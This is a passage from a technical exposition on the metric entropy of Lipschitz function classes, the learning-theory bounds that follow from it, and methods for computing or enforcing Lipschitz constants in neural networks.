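$$H(\varepsilon)\le \log_2 3\cdot\Big(\frac L\varepsilon\Big)^d+\log_2\Big(\frac2\varepsilon+1\Big).$$

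The two bounds differ by a factor of roughly 1.6 · 2^d, which does not depend on L or ε, so the entropy is of order $(L/\varepsilon)^d$. In the Euclidean norm, the same bumps still fit in their cells, so the lower bound still holds. A function that is L-Lipschitz in that norm is √d·L-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, so the upper bound holds with √d·L in place of L. For any fixed d, the entropy is therefore still of order $(L/\varepsilon)^d$.

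For ε = 0.1, the bounds in bits are:

| d | Lower bound, L = 10 | Upper bound, L = 10 | Lower bound, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 161 | 25 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 15,852 | 625 |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 9.5 × 10¹³ |

With ten inputs, specifying one such function takes at least about 10¹⁷ bits, or 12 million gigabytes. Halving L divides the lower bound by 2^d, which is 1,024 for d = 10, but the bound is still exponential in d for any fixed L above 2ε. Once L falls to 2ε, every function in the class varies by at most 2ε over the cube and is within ε of a constant, so the entropy drops to about log₂(1/ε) bits.

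### Smoother classes and parametric families

The bump argument also shows the effect of more smoothness. If the k-th derivatives are bounded, a bump of width w can have a height of order at most $w^k$, since it must start and end flat. A bump of height ε then needs a width of order $\varepsilon^{1/k}$, and only about $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/k}$ such bumps fit in the cube. Kolmogorov proved that this order is correct. *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions* (Clements, 1963) states the theorem in a form that also covers fractional smoothness. If the derivatives of order p change by at most a constant times $\|x-y\|^\alpha$, with 0 < α ≤ 1, then p + α replaces k. Lipschitz functions are the case p = 0, α = 1.

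The exponent depends only on the ratio d/k. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the expression $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/k}$ equals 10²⁰ for k = 1, 10¹⁰ for k = 2 and 10⁴ for k = 5, ignoring constants that depend on d and k. By this measure, functions of ten variables with five bounded derivatives are as complex as functions of two variables with one bounded derivative.

A restriction on shape can reduce entropy as much as extra derivatives do. Gao and Wellner (2015), in *Entropy of Convex Functions on ℝ^d*, cite Bronshtein's result that convex functions with a common Lipschitz bound have entropy of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. Functions with two bounded derivatives have entropy of the same order, even though convex functions can have corners.

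Kolmogorov originally used these counts to study whether functions of many variables can always be composed from functions of fewer variables. Suppose a fixed number of two-variable functions with k bounded derivatives were enough to build every three-variable function with k bounded derivatives. Then we could describe any such three-variable function by describing its pieces, which takes order $(1/\varepsilon)^{2/k}$ bits. But describing the three-variable functions takes order $(1/\varepsilon)^{3/k}$ bits, which is more when ε is small. Some of them therefore have no such composition, a result that Clements credits to Kolmogorov and Vitushkin.

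Families with finitely many parameters are far smaller. Take functions $f_\theta$ with p parameters, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that changing every parameter by at most δ changes the function by at most Cδ. Restricting each parameter to a grid of C/ε values, spaced 2ε/C apart, puts some grid function within ε of every member. The entropy is then at most

$$p\,\log_2(C/\varepsilon).$$

If different parameters give sufficiently different functions, this is also the right order. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 adds about 3.3 bits per parameter to the entropy of such a family, but multiplies the entropy of the Lipschitz class by 10^d. Therefore no family with a fixed p can approximate all L-Lipschitz functions to every accuracy. The count also gives a lower bound on the number of parameters a network needs.

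The constant C matters as much as p. Lanthaler recalls an earlier theorem that a network of fixed size, with a specially designed smooth activation, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This is consistent with the count because the parameters need more and more digits as ε shrinks, so the number of bits grows while p stays fixed.

### Average error instead of worst-case error

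Clements proves that, for fixed d, the entropy has the same order when the distance is the average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the cube instead of the maximum. The count is therefore not large merely because the maximum distance treats two functions as different when they disagree at a single point. Under the average distance, two bump functions that differ in one cell are very close, but most pairs of up-down patterns differ in a substantial share of the cells. Clements keeps a subset of patterns in which every two differ in at least a fixed fraction of cells, and the logarithm of the subset's size is still proportional to the number of cells.

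*Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (Bizeul and Klartag, 2025) bounds the entropy of 1-Lipschitz functions of d independent standard Gaussian inputs, where the functions have mean square at most 1 and the distance is the root-mean-square difference. For ε between $d^{-1/4}$ and 1, the entropy is about $d^{\,c/\varepsilon^2}$, with a different constant c in the upper and lower bounds. So when ε stays fixed and d grows, the entropy grows as a power of d rather than exponentially.

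The upper bound uses the known fact that some polynomial of degree m approximates any 1-Lipschitz function of Gaussian inputs with a mean squared error of at most 1/(m + 1). A degree of order 1/ε² is therefore enough for a root-mean-square error of ε. A polynomial of degree m in d variables has $\binom{d+m}{m}$ coefficients, which grows like $d^m$ for fixed m. With m = 3, the root-mean-square error is at most 1/2, and the number of coefficients is 286 for d = 10 and about 168 million for d = 1,000. The proof of the lower bound starts with random polynomials, cuts off their extreme values and smooths the result until it is Lipschitz. This produces a large set of functions that are far from one another.

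So a Lipschitz bound avoids exponential growth in d if a moderate average error is acceptable. High accuracy is still hard to achieve, because halving ε multiplies the exponent by about four.

### Data on a smaller set

The inputs to a learning problem rarely fill the cube. If they all lie in some subset K, only the functions' values on K matter. By the McShane–Whitney theorem, every L-Lipschitz function on K extends to an L-Lipschitz function on the cube, so the class to count is the set of all L-Lipschitz functions on K.

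On a smooth curve of length 1, the one-variable bound applies. As a function of distance along the curve, f is L-Lipschitz on an interval of length 1, so 103 bits are enough for L = 10 and ε = 0.1, regardless of the number of coordinates. On the full cube with 3,072 coordinates, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the lower bound for the same L and ε is 50³⁰⁷² bits, a number with 5,220 digits.

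The general argument works in any metric space, and *Non-parametric Binary regression in metric spaces with KL loss* (2020) gives a version for functions with values between 0 and 1. The argument uses a net of points in K that are at least ε/(4L) apart, with every input within ε/(4L) of a net point. Rounding f at the net points to multiples of ε/2 gives values that obey a Lipschitz bound of 2L, so the McShane–Whitney formulas extend them to a 2L-Lipschitz function on all of K. This extension differs from f at any input by at most ε/4 + ε/4 + ε/2 = ε, where the terms bound the rounding error, the change in f from the nearest net point and the change in the extension from that point. Each net point has at most 3/ε possible rounded values, so the entropy is at most the size of the net times log₂(3/ε).

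Lanthaler proves a lower bound using bumps centred on well-separated points of K. For 1-Lipschitz functions and ε ≤ 1/3, the entropy is at least the number of balls of radius 6ε needed to cover K. Together, the two bounds show that the entropy of the Lipschitz functions on a set equals the set's covering number, up to constants and a logarithm.

This is where the doubling dimension comes in. If K has diameter 1 and doubling dimension k, a single ball of radius 1 contains it, $2^k$ balls of radius 1/2 cover it, and after m halvings $2^{km}$ balls of radius $2^{-m}$ do. A net of spacing r therefore has of order $(1/r)^k$ points, and the entropy is at most of order

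$$\Big(\frac L\varepsilon\Big)^k\log\frac1\varepsilon.$$

The exponent no longer contains the number of coordinates. This doesn't help for the full space $\mathbb{R}^d$, where k is proportional to d. But Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space has a low doubling dimension under mild conditions on its curvature.

Real data may lie only near such a surface. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) extends the estimate to this case by replacing the sample with nearby points that have a low doubling dimension. Moving an input by η changes the value of an L-Lipschitz function by at most Lη, so the replacement has little effect as long as η is small compared with ε/L.

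The set K can also be much larger than a cube. In operator learning, the inputs are themselves functions, such as the initial temperatures along a rod. Lanthaler considers inputs that are functions of d variables with s bounded derivatives. Specifying one of these inputs to accuracy ε takes of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/s}$ bits, so the covering number of K is exponential in $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/s}$. The entropy of the Lipschitz maps on K is at least as large as this covering number, up to the constant in the exponent.

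## What the count implies for learning from samples

If someone fixes a function before seeing any data, its training error is a reliable estimate of its error on new data. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the two errors differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.043. The inequality no longer applies when a learning program chooses the function, because the program sees the data first and tends to choose functions whose training error happens to be low.

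The standard remedy is to bound the generalisation gap for every candidate at once. If each of N candidates has a failure probability of at most δ/N, then by the union bound the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap is at most √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)). This bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so going from one candidate to a million raises it only from 0.043 to 0.094.

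### One cover, then many

The L-Lipschitz class is infinite, but a finite number N(ε) of ε-balls covers it. If the loss is |f(x) − y|, replacing f by the centre of its ball changes the training error and the expected error by at most ε each. Applying the finite bound to the centres gives

$$\text{gap}\le 2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N(\varepsilon)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The entropy ln N(ε) is of order $(L/\varepsilon)^d$, so a small ε makes the second term large. The two terms balance when ε is of order $L^{d/(d+2)}n^{-1/(d+2)}$. For d = 1 the gap then shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for a single function. Part of this slowness comes from the proof, which uses a single resolution ε. Combining all resolutions gives a better bound, as Wu (2025) shows in *Statistical Foundation of Learning* for the non-decreasing functions, a class of similar size.

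The better argument goes through the *Rademacher complexity* of a class F. Attach a random sign σᵢ = ±1 to each sample point and measure how well the best function in the class correlates with the signs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in F}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

The expectation is over the signs and the sample. A single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. The two constant functions 1 and −1 together have complexity of about 0.8/√n. A class with values between −1 and 1 that can match every pattern of signs has complexity 1. By the McShane–Whitney theorem, L-Lipschitz functions can match every pattern whenever the sample points are at least 2/L apart. In the maximum norm, the unit cube has room for at least $(L/2)^d$ such points. For L = 10 and d = 10, these functions can fit arbitrary labels on a well-spread sample of almost ten million points.

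The expected value of the largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. The proof replaces the population average with the average over a second, imaginary sample. Swapping $x_i$ with its counterpart $x_i'$ does not change the expected value, since both have the same distribution, but it flips the sign of $f(x_i)-f(x_i')$. We can therefore multiply these differences by random signs, and splitting each difference into its two terms gives the factor of 2. A 1-Lipschitz loss such as the absolute error does not increase the complexity, so the bound also holds with the complexity of F in place of that of the losses.

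For a finite set of N functions whose root-mean-square size on the sample is at most r, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by $r\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$. Richard Dudley's method of *chaining* exploits the factor r:

1. Take covers at radii $\varepsilon_j=2^{-j}\Delta$, where Δ is the diameter of the class, and let $f_j$ be the centre nearest to f in the j-th cover.
2. Write f as a coarse approximation plus the corrections $f_j-f_{j-1}$.
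3. Each correction has size at most $\varepsilon_j+\varepsilon_{j-1}=3\varepsilon_j$, and there are at most $N(\varepsilon_j)^2$ different ones.
4. Apply Massart's lemma at each level and add up the results.

The fine covers contain enormous numbers of functions, but the corrections they supply are small. The sum becomes *Dudley's integral*:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)\le 12\,\inf_{\alpha>0}\left(\alpha+\int_\alpha^{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon)}{n}}\,d\varepsilon\right).$$

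### The rates for the whole class

We can take L = 1, because an L-Lipschitz function is L times a 1-Lipschitz one. We also fix the value of f at one point of the cube, because letting that value vary over a bounded range adds only a term of order 1/√n. The entropy is then of order $\varepsilon^{-d}$, so the integrand is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/2}/\sqrt n$.

- For d = 1, the integral of $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ from 0 to 1 is 2, so the complexity is of order L/√n.
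- For d = 2, the integral of 1/ε from α to 1 is ln(1/α). Taking α = 1/√n gives order L·ln(n)/√n.
- For d > 2, the fine scales dominate and the integral is of order $\alpha^{1-d/2}$. Taking $\alpha=n^{-1/d}$ makes both terms the same size, and the complexity is of order $L\,n^{-1/d}$.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet obtained the rate $n^{-1/d}$ for d ≥ 3 in their work on Lipschitz classifiers. If the functions must also stay between 0 and 1, the dependence on L improves from L to √L when d = 1 and L is large, but the rate for d > 2 stays the same.

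The largest gap between a sample average and a population average, over all 1-Lipschitz functions, equals the *Wasserstein-1 distance* between the sample and the population. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. A 1-Lipschitz function's values at two points differ by at most the distance between them, so its averages under the two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein-1 distance. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, some 1-Lipschitz function attains this bound.

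This lets us use a large literature on how fast samples approach their populations. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved finite-sample bounds with the same three rates. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, derived usable constants. For any distribution on the unit cube with the maximum norm, the expected distance is at most 2.42/√n for d = 1, (0.73 ln n + 1)/√n for d = 2 and $3.72\,n^{-1/3}$ for d = 3.

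The rate for d > 2 cannot be improved for the class as a whole. Let the inputs be uniform on the cube, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sample point. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its sample average is zero. The points within distance r of the sample fill a volume of at most $n(2r)^d$, so a share of at least $1-n(2r)^d$ lies farther away. Integrating over r shows that the population average of f is at least

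$$\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

Fournier's constants and this lower bound give the following sample sizes for an expected gap of 0.1 with L = 1:

| d | Examples that are enough for any distribution | Examples needed for uniform inputs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 586 | 3 |
| 2 | 5,300 | 12 |
| 3 | 51,000 | 53 |
| 5 | 4 million | 1,256 |
| 9 | 220 billion | 757,000 |

The columns are far apart, but both grow exponentially with d.

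No learning method escapes this rate in the worst case, even without noise. This includes sensible methods that would never choose the nearest-distance function when the correct answer is zero everywhere. Suppose the cube is divided into 2n cells and the target has a bump in each, pointing up or down at random. At least half the cells contain no example, and the data don't show which way their bumps point. The average error of any method is then of order $L\,n^{-1/d}$ for fixed d.

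Easier distributions allow faster rates. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, replace d by a dimension of the distribution, which can be much lower. They also show that the rate can change as n grows. For example, a population of a hundred tight clusters behaves like a hundred points until the gap shrinks to about the width of the clusters. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) extends such bounds to unbounded spaces and notes that convergence is often much faster for small samples than for large ones.

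### Regression with noisy labels

Suppose $y_i=f(x_i)$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², where f is L-Lipschitz and the inputs are spread evenly over the cube. A simple estimator divides the cube into cells of side h and predicts the average label in each cell. Within a cell, f varies by at most Lh, so the squared bias is at most L²h². Each cell contains about $nh^d$ examples, so the noise contributes a variance of about $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$.

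Wider cells increase the bias and reduce the variance. The two are equal at $h=(\sigma^2/(nL^2))^{1/(d+2)}$, which gives a mean squared error of order

$$L^{2d/(d+2)}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{2/(d+2)}.$$

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no estimator has a better rate for this class. The bumps again explain why. A bump of width h has a height of about Lh, and the $nh^d$ noisy labels in its cell cannot show which way it points unless (Lh)² exceeds $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$. That is the same balance as before. Halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as many examples for d = 1 and 64 times as many for d = 10. (If the noise is so weak that the formula gives cells with less than one example each, the noise-free limit of order $L^2n^{-2/d}$ applies instead.)

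For the squared loss with d = 10, the uniform bound guarantees only an excess error of order $n^{-0.1}$, whereas cell averages achieve about $n^{-0.17}$. The bound is weaker because it must hold for every function in the class, including those that no good estimator would return.

The best cell width depends on L, which the learner rarely knows. *Structural risk minimisation* uses the data to choose L. It considers the classes with L = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives the k-th class a failure probability of δ/(2k²). These probabilities add up to less than δ, so all the gap bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, though each bound gains an extra term of order √(ln k/n). The learner fits the best function in each class and keeps the one with the smallest sum of training error and gap bound. A larger sample reduces the penalty for a large L, so the selected L tends to grow with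 n.

Gottlieb and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their regression method. The search over L is short because their bound exceeds 1 once L reaches n, and a number of candidates proportional to ln n is enough for a fixed precision and dimension. The bound is useful for comparing values of L, but its constants make it far too loose as a numerical guarantee. For 1-Lipschitz functions on the unit interval, the guaranteed gap falls below 0.1 only with more than 10¹⁷ examples.

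### Classification with a margin

A classifier's prediction depends only on the sign of its score, so errors in the score smaller than the margin γ do not change it. This suggests counting functions at the fixed resolution γ rather than at ever finer resolutions.

The *fat-shattering dimension* makes this precise. A class γ-shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them ±1, some function in the class gives every point the correct sign with a score of absolute value at least γ. The dimension is the size of the largest such set. (The general definition compares scores with a threshold that may vary from point to point, but Gottlieb and colleagues show that zero is enough for Lipschitz functions.) Two points with opposite labels have scores at least 2γ apart, so they must lie at least 2γ/L apart. Every pair gets opposite labels in some labelling, so the whole set has this spacing.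 In a space of doubling dimension k, it therefore has at most

$$\left(\frac{L\cdot\text{diameter}}{\gamma}\right)^k$$

points. Conversely, the McShane–Whitney theorem shows that the class shatters every set with this spacing.

Suppose an L-Lipschitz function classifies all n training points correctly with a margin of at least 1. Gottlieb and colleagues bound its probability of misclassifying a new point by D/n times a constant and two logarithmic factors, where $D=(16L\cdot\text{diameter})^k$. If the function misses that margin on some share of the sample, the bound becomes that share plus a term of order √(D/n), again with logarithmic factors. The dimension k still enters exponentially, but through the constant D instead of the rate. When no training point misses the margin and n is large compared with D, the bound falls like 1/n, up to logarithms, instead of $n^{-1/k}$.

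This also improves on the classical analysis of the nearest-neighbour rule, whose bound decreases only like $n^{-1/(k+1)}$. That slow rate is real for small samples, because some distributions keep the rule's error above a fixed constant when n is well below $(L+1)^k$. The newer bound needs many examples to become informative. With L times the diameter equal to 10 and k = 1, D is 160, and the bound drops below 0.1 at just under two million examples.

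Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, apply the same idea to 1-Lipschitz neural networks that abstain when the score is between −γ and γ. They bound the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points on which the classifiers can produce every labelling. For inputs in a region X of $\mathbb{R}^d$ that is wide compared with γ, it is at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\gamma}\right)^d\frac{\mathrm{vol}(X)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)},$$

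where B is the unit ball. They also state a lower bound with 1/γ in place of 3/γ, but their proof requires points 2γ apart, which supports only 1/(2γ). Either way, the number of layers and neurons does not appear. A network can be as large as one likes without raising this bound, whereas the bounds based on layer weights depend on the particular network.

The guarantee disappears when the margin γ is 0. For any finite set of distinct points with any labels, let r be half the smallest distance between them. A 1-Lipschitz function can take the values ±r with the correct signs, so the VC dimension without a margin is infinite. Rescaling can make any Lipschitz score 1-Lipschitz without changing its signs, so the constraint alone does not restrict the signs. Béthune and colleagues demonstrated this by training a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with random labels.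 It reached 99.96% training accuracy.

They also prove that, for a fixed L and a Lipschitz loss, the smallest achievable training loss converges to the smallest achievable expected loss. This is consistent with the infinite VC dimension because the misclassification rate, which jumps when the score crosses zero, is not a Lipschitz loss.

In practice, one can adjust the temperature parameter τ of the loss instead of the Lipschitz constant L. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is $\ln(1+e^{-\tau yf(x)})$, so multiplying τ by ten has the same effect on the fit as allowing a Lipschitz constant ten times larger. Béthune and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set with several values of τ. Small values gave a small gap between training and validation accuracy, but the accuracy levelled off early. With larger values, closing the gap took more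 examples, and an unconstrained network overfitted severely.

### Replacing the worst slope by the average slope

All these bounds use the largest slope anywhere. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, object that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large, even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else and hardly any data fall near that pair. They define the local slope of f at x as

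$$\Lambda_f(x)=\sup_{y\ne x}\frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{\rho(x,y)}$$

and average it over the distribution of the inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest local slope, so the average never exceeds it.

A function's average slope can be finite even when its Lipschitz constant is infinite. The step function on [0, 1] that jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2 has no finite Lipschitz constant, and its local slope at x is 1/|x − 1/2|. If the inputs are uniform on the two outer quarters of the interval, the average slope is 4 ln 2, or about 2.8. If they are uniform on the whole interval, the average is infinite too, but a weaker average is still finite. This weaker average is the maximum over t of t times the probability that the slope is at least t, and here it equals 2. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that it is enough to control the generalisation gap, although their bound falls very slowly, roughly like $n^{-1/(8d)}$.

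Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023), in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, found the correct rate for labels without noise. With average slope $\bar L$, the error is of order

$$\bar L^{\,d/(d+1)}\,n^{-1/(d+1)}$$

up to logarithms, and no learner can improve on this for the class. The corresponding rate for a worst-case constant L is $L\,n^{-1/d}$, so using the average costs about as much as one extra dimension. Their lower bound shows where the cost comes from. Put nearly all the probability on one isolated point and spread the remaining share ε over a fine grid with arbitrary labels. The slope on the grid can be as large as $\bar L/\varepsilon$ while the average stays near $\bar L$, and only one example in 1/ε lands on the grid.

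The exchange is often worthwhile. For example, with d = 3, L = 100 and $\bar L=2$, the average-slope rate is smaller for every n below about 2 × 10²¹, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The upper bound counts *brackets* instead of balls. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below f and one above it, and its size is the average distance between them. Ordinary covers in average distance are not enough, because two functions can be close on average over the population but far apart on the sample. Where f is steep, the bracket can run from 0 to 1, because a bound on the average slope keeps the probability of steep regions small. The resulting count does not depend on the distribution.

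The learner still cannot tell which functions belong to the class, because it does not know the distribution. Hanneke and colleagues use the average slope between sample points in place of the true average and prove that, for any fixed function, the sample average is unlikely to exceed the true one by much more than logarithmic factors. Their algorithm for noisy labels took exponential time. Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023) replaced it with a polynomial-time one in *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness*. A linear program finds new labels that fit the data as well as possible under a limit on the sample's average slope, and an approximate extension of these labels gives predictions at new inputs. The excess error is of order $\bar L^{\,d/(d+2)}n^{-1/(d+2)}$ up to logarithms, the same powers as in the one-resolution bound for the Lipschitz class. Fitting takes between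 n⁴ and n⁵ steps and each prediction about n², so the method is practical only for small samples.

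## Building neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The bounds for Lipschitz classes are useful only if we know a Lipschitz constant L for the learned function. Extension methods guarantee one by construction, but they have to search the training data for every prediction. A neural network does not need that search, but ordinary training neither limits its Lipschitz constant nor determines its value.

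### Computing the exact constant

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. While no neuron switches, the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. The matrix of that map is

$$W_k D_{k-1} W_{k-1}\cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where each D is diagonal, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the on-off patterns that actually occur. It is finite because there are finitely many patterns, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of them.

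No fast method avoids this search in general. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP. Their proof uses networks of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_j \max(0,\ w_j\cdot x)$$

with linearly independent vectors $w_j$. The gradient at x is the sum of the $w_j$ whose neurons are on. Because the vectors are independent, every subset of neurons is on for some x. Lip(f) is therefore the length of the longest vector obtainable by adding up a subset of the $w_j$, and finding that subset is a known NP-hard problem.

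With few inputs the search is feasible, since n neurons in one hidden layer divide a d-dimensional input space into only about $n^d$ regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard strengthening of P ≠ NP. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any factor. A final ReLU makes the network zero everywhere unless the layers below it produce a positive value somewhere, so any such approximation would have to distinguish a constant of zero from a positive one. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) had earlier ruled out good polynomial-time approximations in the maximum norm, also assuming the exponential time hypothesis.

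These are worst-case results, so they leave room for upper bounds that work well on particular networks.

### How loose the upper bounds are

Consider a network with one input and 100 hidden neurons:

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)+\max(0,x-2)-\dots-\max(0,x-99).$$

The graph of f rises with slope 1 from 0 to 1, stays flat from 1 to 2, rises again from 2 to 3, and so on, so Lip(f) = 1. The first weight matrix is a column of 100 ones and has spectral norm √100 = 10. The second is a row of alternating 1s and −1s, also with norm 10. Multiplying the two norms therefore gives an upper bound of 100 on Lip(f).

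The bound is too large for two reasons. First, a change in x pushes all the neurons in the same direction, but the second matrix attains its norm only when neighbouring neurons move in opposite directions. Given this mismatch, the slope would be largest, at 50, if ReLU switched off only the 50 neurons with a minus sign. Second, no x produces that pattern, because a neuron is on only if all the neurons before it are on.

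Trained networks show the same effect. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with only two inputs, so that a grid search could find the Lipschitz constant almost exactly. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the product bound was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17.1. Their method, SeqLip, takes the best on-off pattern for each hidden layer separately and lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463.

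They explain the gap by noting that successive layers stretch most in different directions. For two random directions in a wide layer, the best choice of switches gives an overlap of only 1/π. If each matrix stretches one random direction far more than all others, the product bound is too large by a factor of about π per hidden layer, or nearly 100 for five weight matrices. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip's estimate was about 5.5 million. Nobody knows how far either is from the true Lipschitz constant.

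A tighter method, LipSDP, comes from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Take two inputs that differ by δ, and let $u_j$ and $v_j$ be the resulting changes in the input and output of neuron j. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so $v_j$ lies between 0 and $u_j$, and hence $v_j(u_j-v_j)\ge 0$. Now look for weights $\lambda_j\ge 0$ and a number L such that

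$$\|\text{change in output}\|^2+\sum_j\lambda_j v_j(u_j-v_j)\ \le\ L^2\|\delta\|^2$$

for all vectors δ and v. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so any such L is a valid Lipschitz bound. Each $u_j$ depends linearly on δ and v, which means that the condition only requires a certain symmetric matrix to have no positive eigenvalue. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, finds the smallest L.

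These bounds almost equalled the true constants for networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, but they can be looser. For the 100-neuron network above, the program returns 50 because the inequalities allow each neuron any slope between 0 and 1, regardless of the other neurons' slopes.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, note that it grows with the cube of the number of neurons, and that the condition is no longer convex when the weights also vary, as in training. They restore convexity with a change of variables. To reduce computation, they also split the condition into one per layer, but by their theorem the best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, so solving the split problem exactly gives the product bound again.

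Even a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant is of little use if the constant is large. The alternative is to choose layers that keep the product bound small. A network of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz, and multiplying its output by L makes it L-Lipschitz. Orthogonal matrices, the square matrices with WᵀW = I, are especially suitable because all their singular values are 1. They preserve every distance, so a stack of them has a constant of exactly 1.

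### Penalties on the weights

*Parseval networks*, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, as Brau and colleagues point out, gradient descent on the penalty alone replaces W with $W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\big)$. This is a classical iteration due to Björck and Bowie, and it changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps.

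During training, however, the gradient of the main loss pulls W away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few steps of the iteration after each update. The singular values end up near 1 but can exceed it. Small excesses multiply across layers, so if each of 30 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product bound is 4.3.

Weight decay, a simpler penalty, guarantees a bound on the spectral norm of each weight matrix if the optimiser limits the size of its steps. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) uses the optimiser Muon, whose updates have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − λη at each step, so a matrix with spectral norm w has norm at most (1 − λη)w + η after the step. If w is at most 1/λ, the norm after the step is also at most 1/λ.

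They also designed a *spectral soft cap*, which lowers the large singular values and hardly changes the small ones. A small CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Muon and this cap had a product bound of 15.2. A network of equal accuracy, trained with weight decay and the more common optimiser AdamW, had a bound of 7,619. At least in this small network, most of the larger bound came from the training method and did not improve accuracy.

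### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz for any parameters

A reparameterised layer has a parameter matrix θ that the optimiser can change without restriction. The layer applies a map computed from θ by a formula that guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the table, θ is square, A = θ − θᵀ, σ is ReLU, and the linear layers omit their biases.

| Method | Output of the layer for input x |
|---|---|
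| Spectral normalisation | $\theta x/\lVert\theta\rVert$ |
| Björck iteration | $Wx$, with W the limit of $W_{i+1}=W_i\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W_i^\top W_i)\big)$ from $W_0=\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ |
| Cayley transform | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}x$ |
| Matrix exponential | $\exp(A)\,x=\big(I+A+\tfrac{A^2}{2!}+\tfrac{A^3}{3!}+\cdots\big)x$ |
| LOT | $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}x$ |
| AOL | $\theta D x$, with D diagonal and $D_{ii}=\big(\sum_j\lvert\theta^\top\theta\rvert_{ij}\big)^{-1/2}$ |
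| CPL | $x-\tfrac{2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta^\top\sigma(\theta x+b)$ |
| SLL | $x-2\,\theta^\top T^{-1}\sigma(\theta x+b)$, with T diagonal and $T_{ii}=\sum_j\lvert\theta\theta^\top\rvert_{ij}$ |

*Spectral normalisation* divides θ by its largest singular value, ‖θ‖. The power method estimates this value by multiplying a vector alternately by θ and θᵀ, rescaling after each multiplication. Since θ changes little between training steps, one round per step is enough if it starts from the previous vector, as *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024) explains. However, dividing by ‖θ‖ shrinks every direction by the same factor. Singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 0.25 and 0.125, so a few layers can remove most of the signal.

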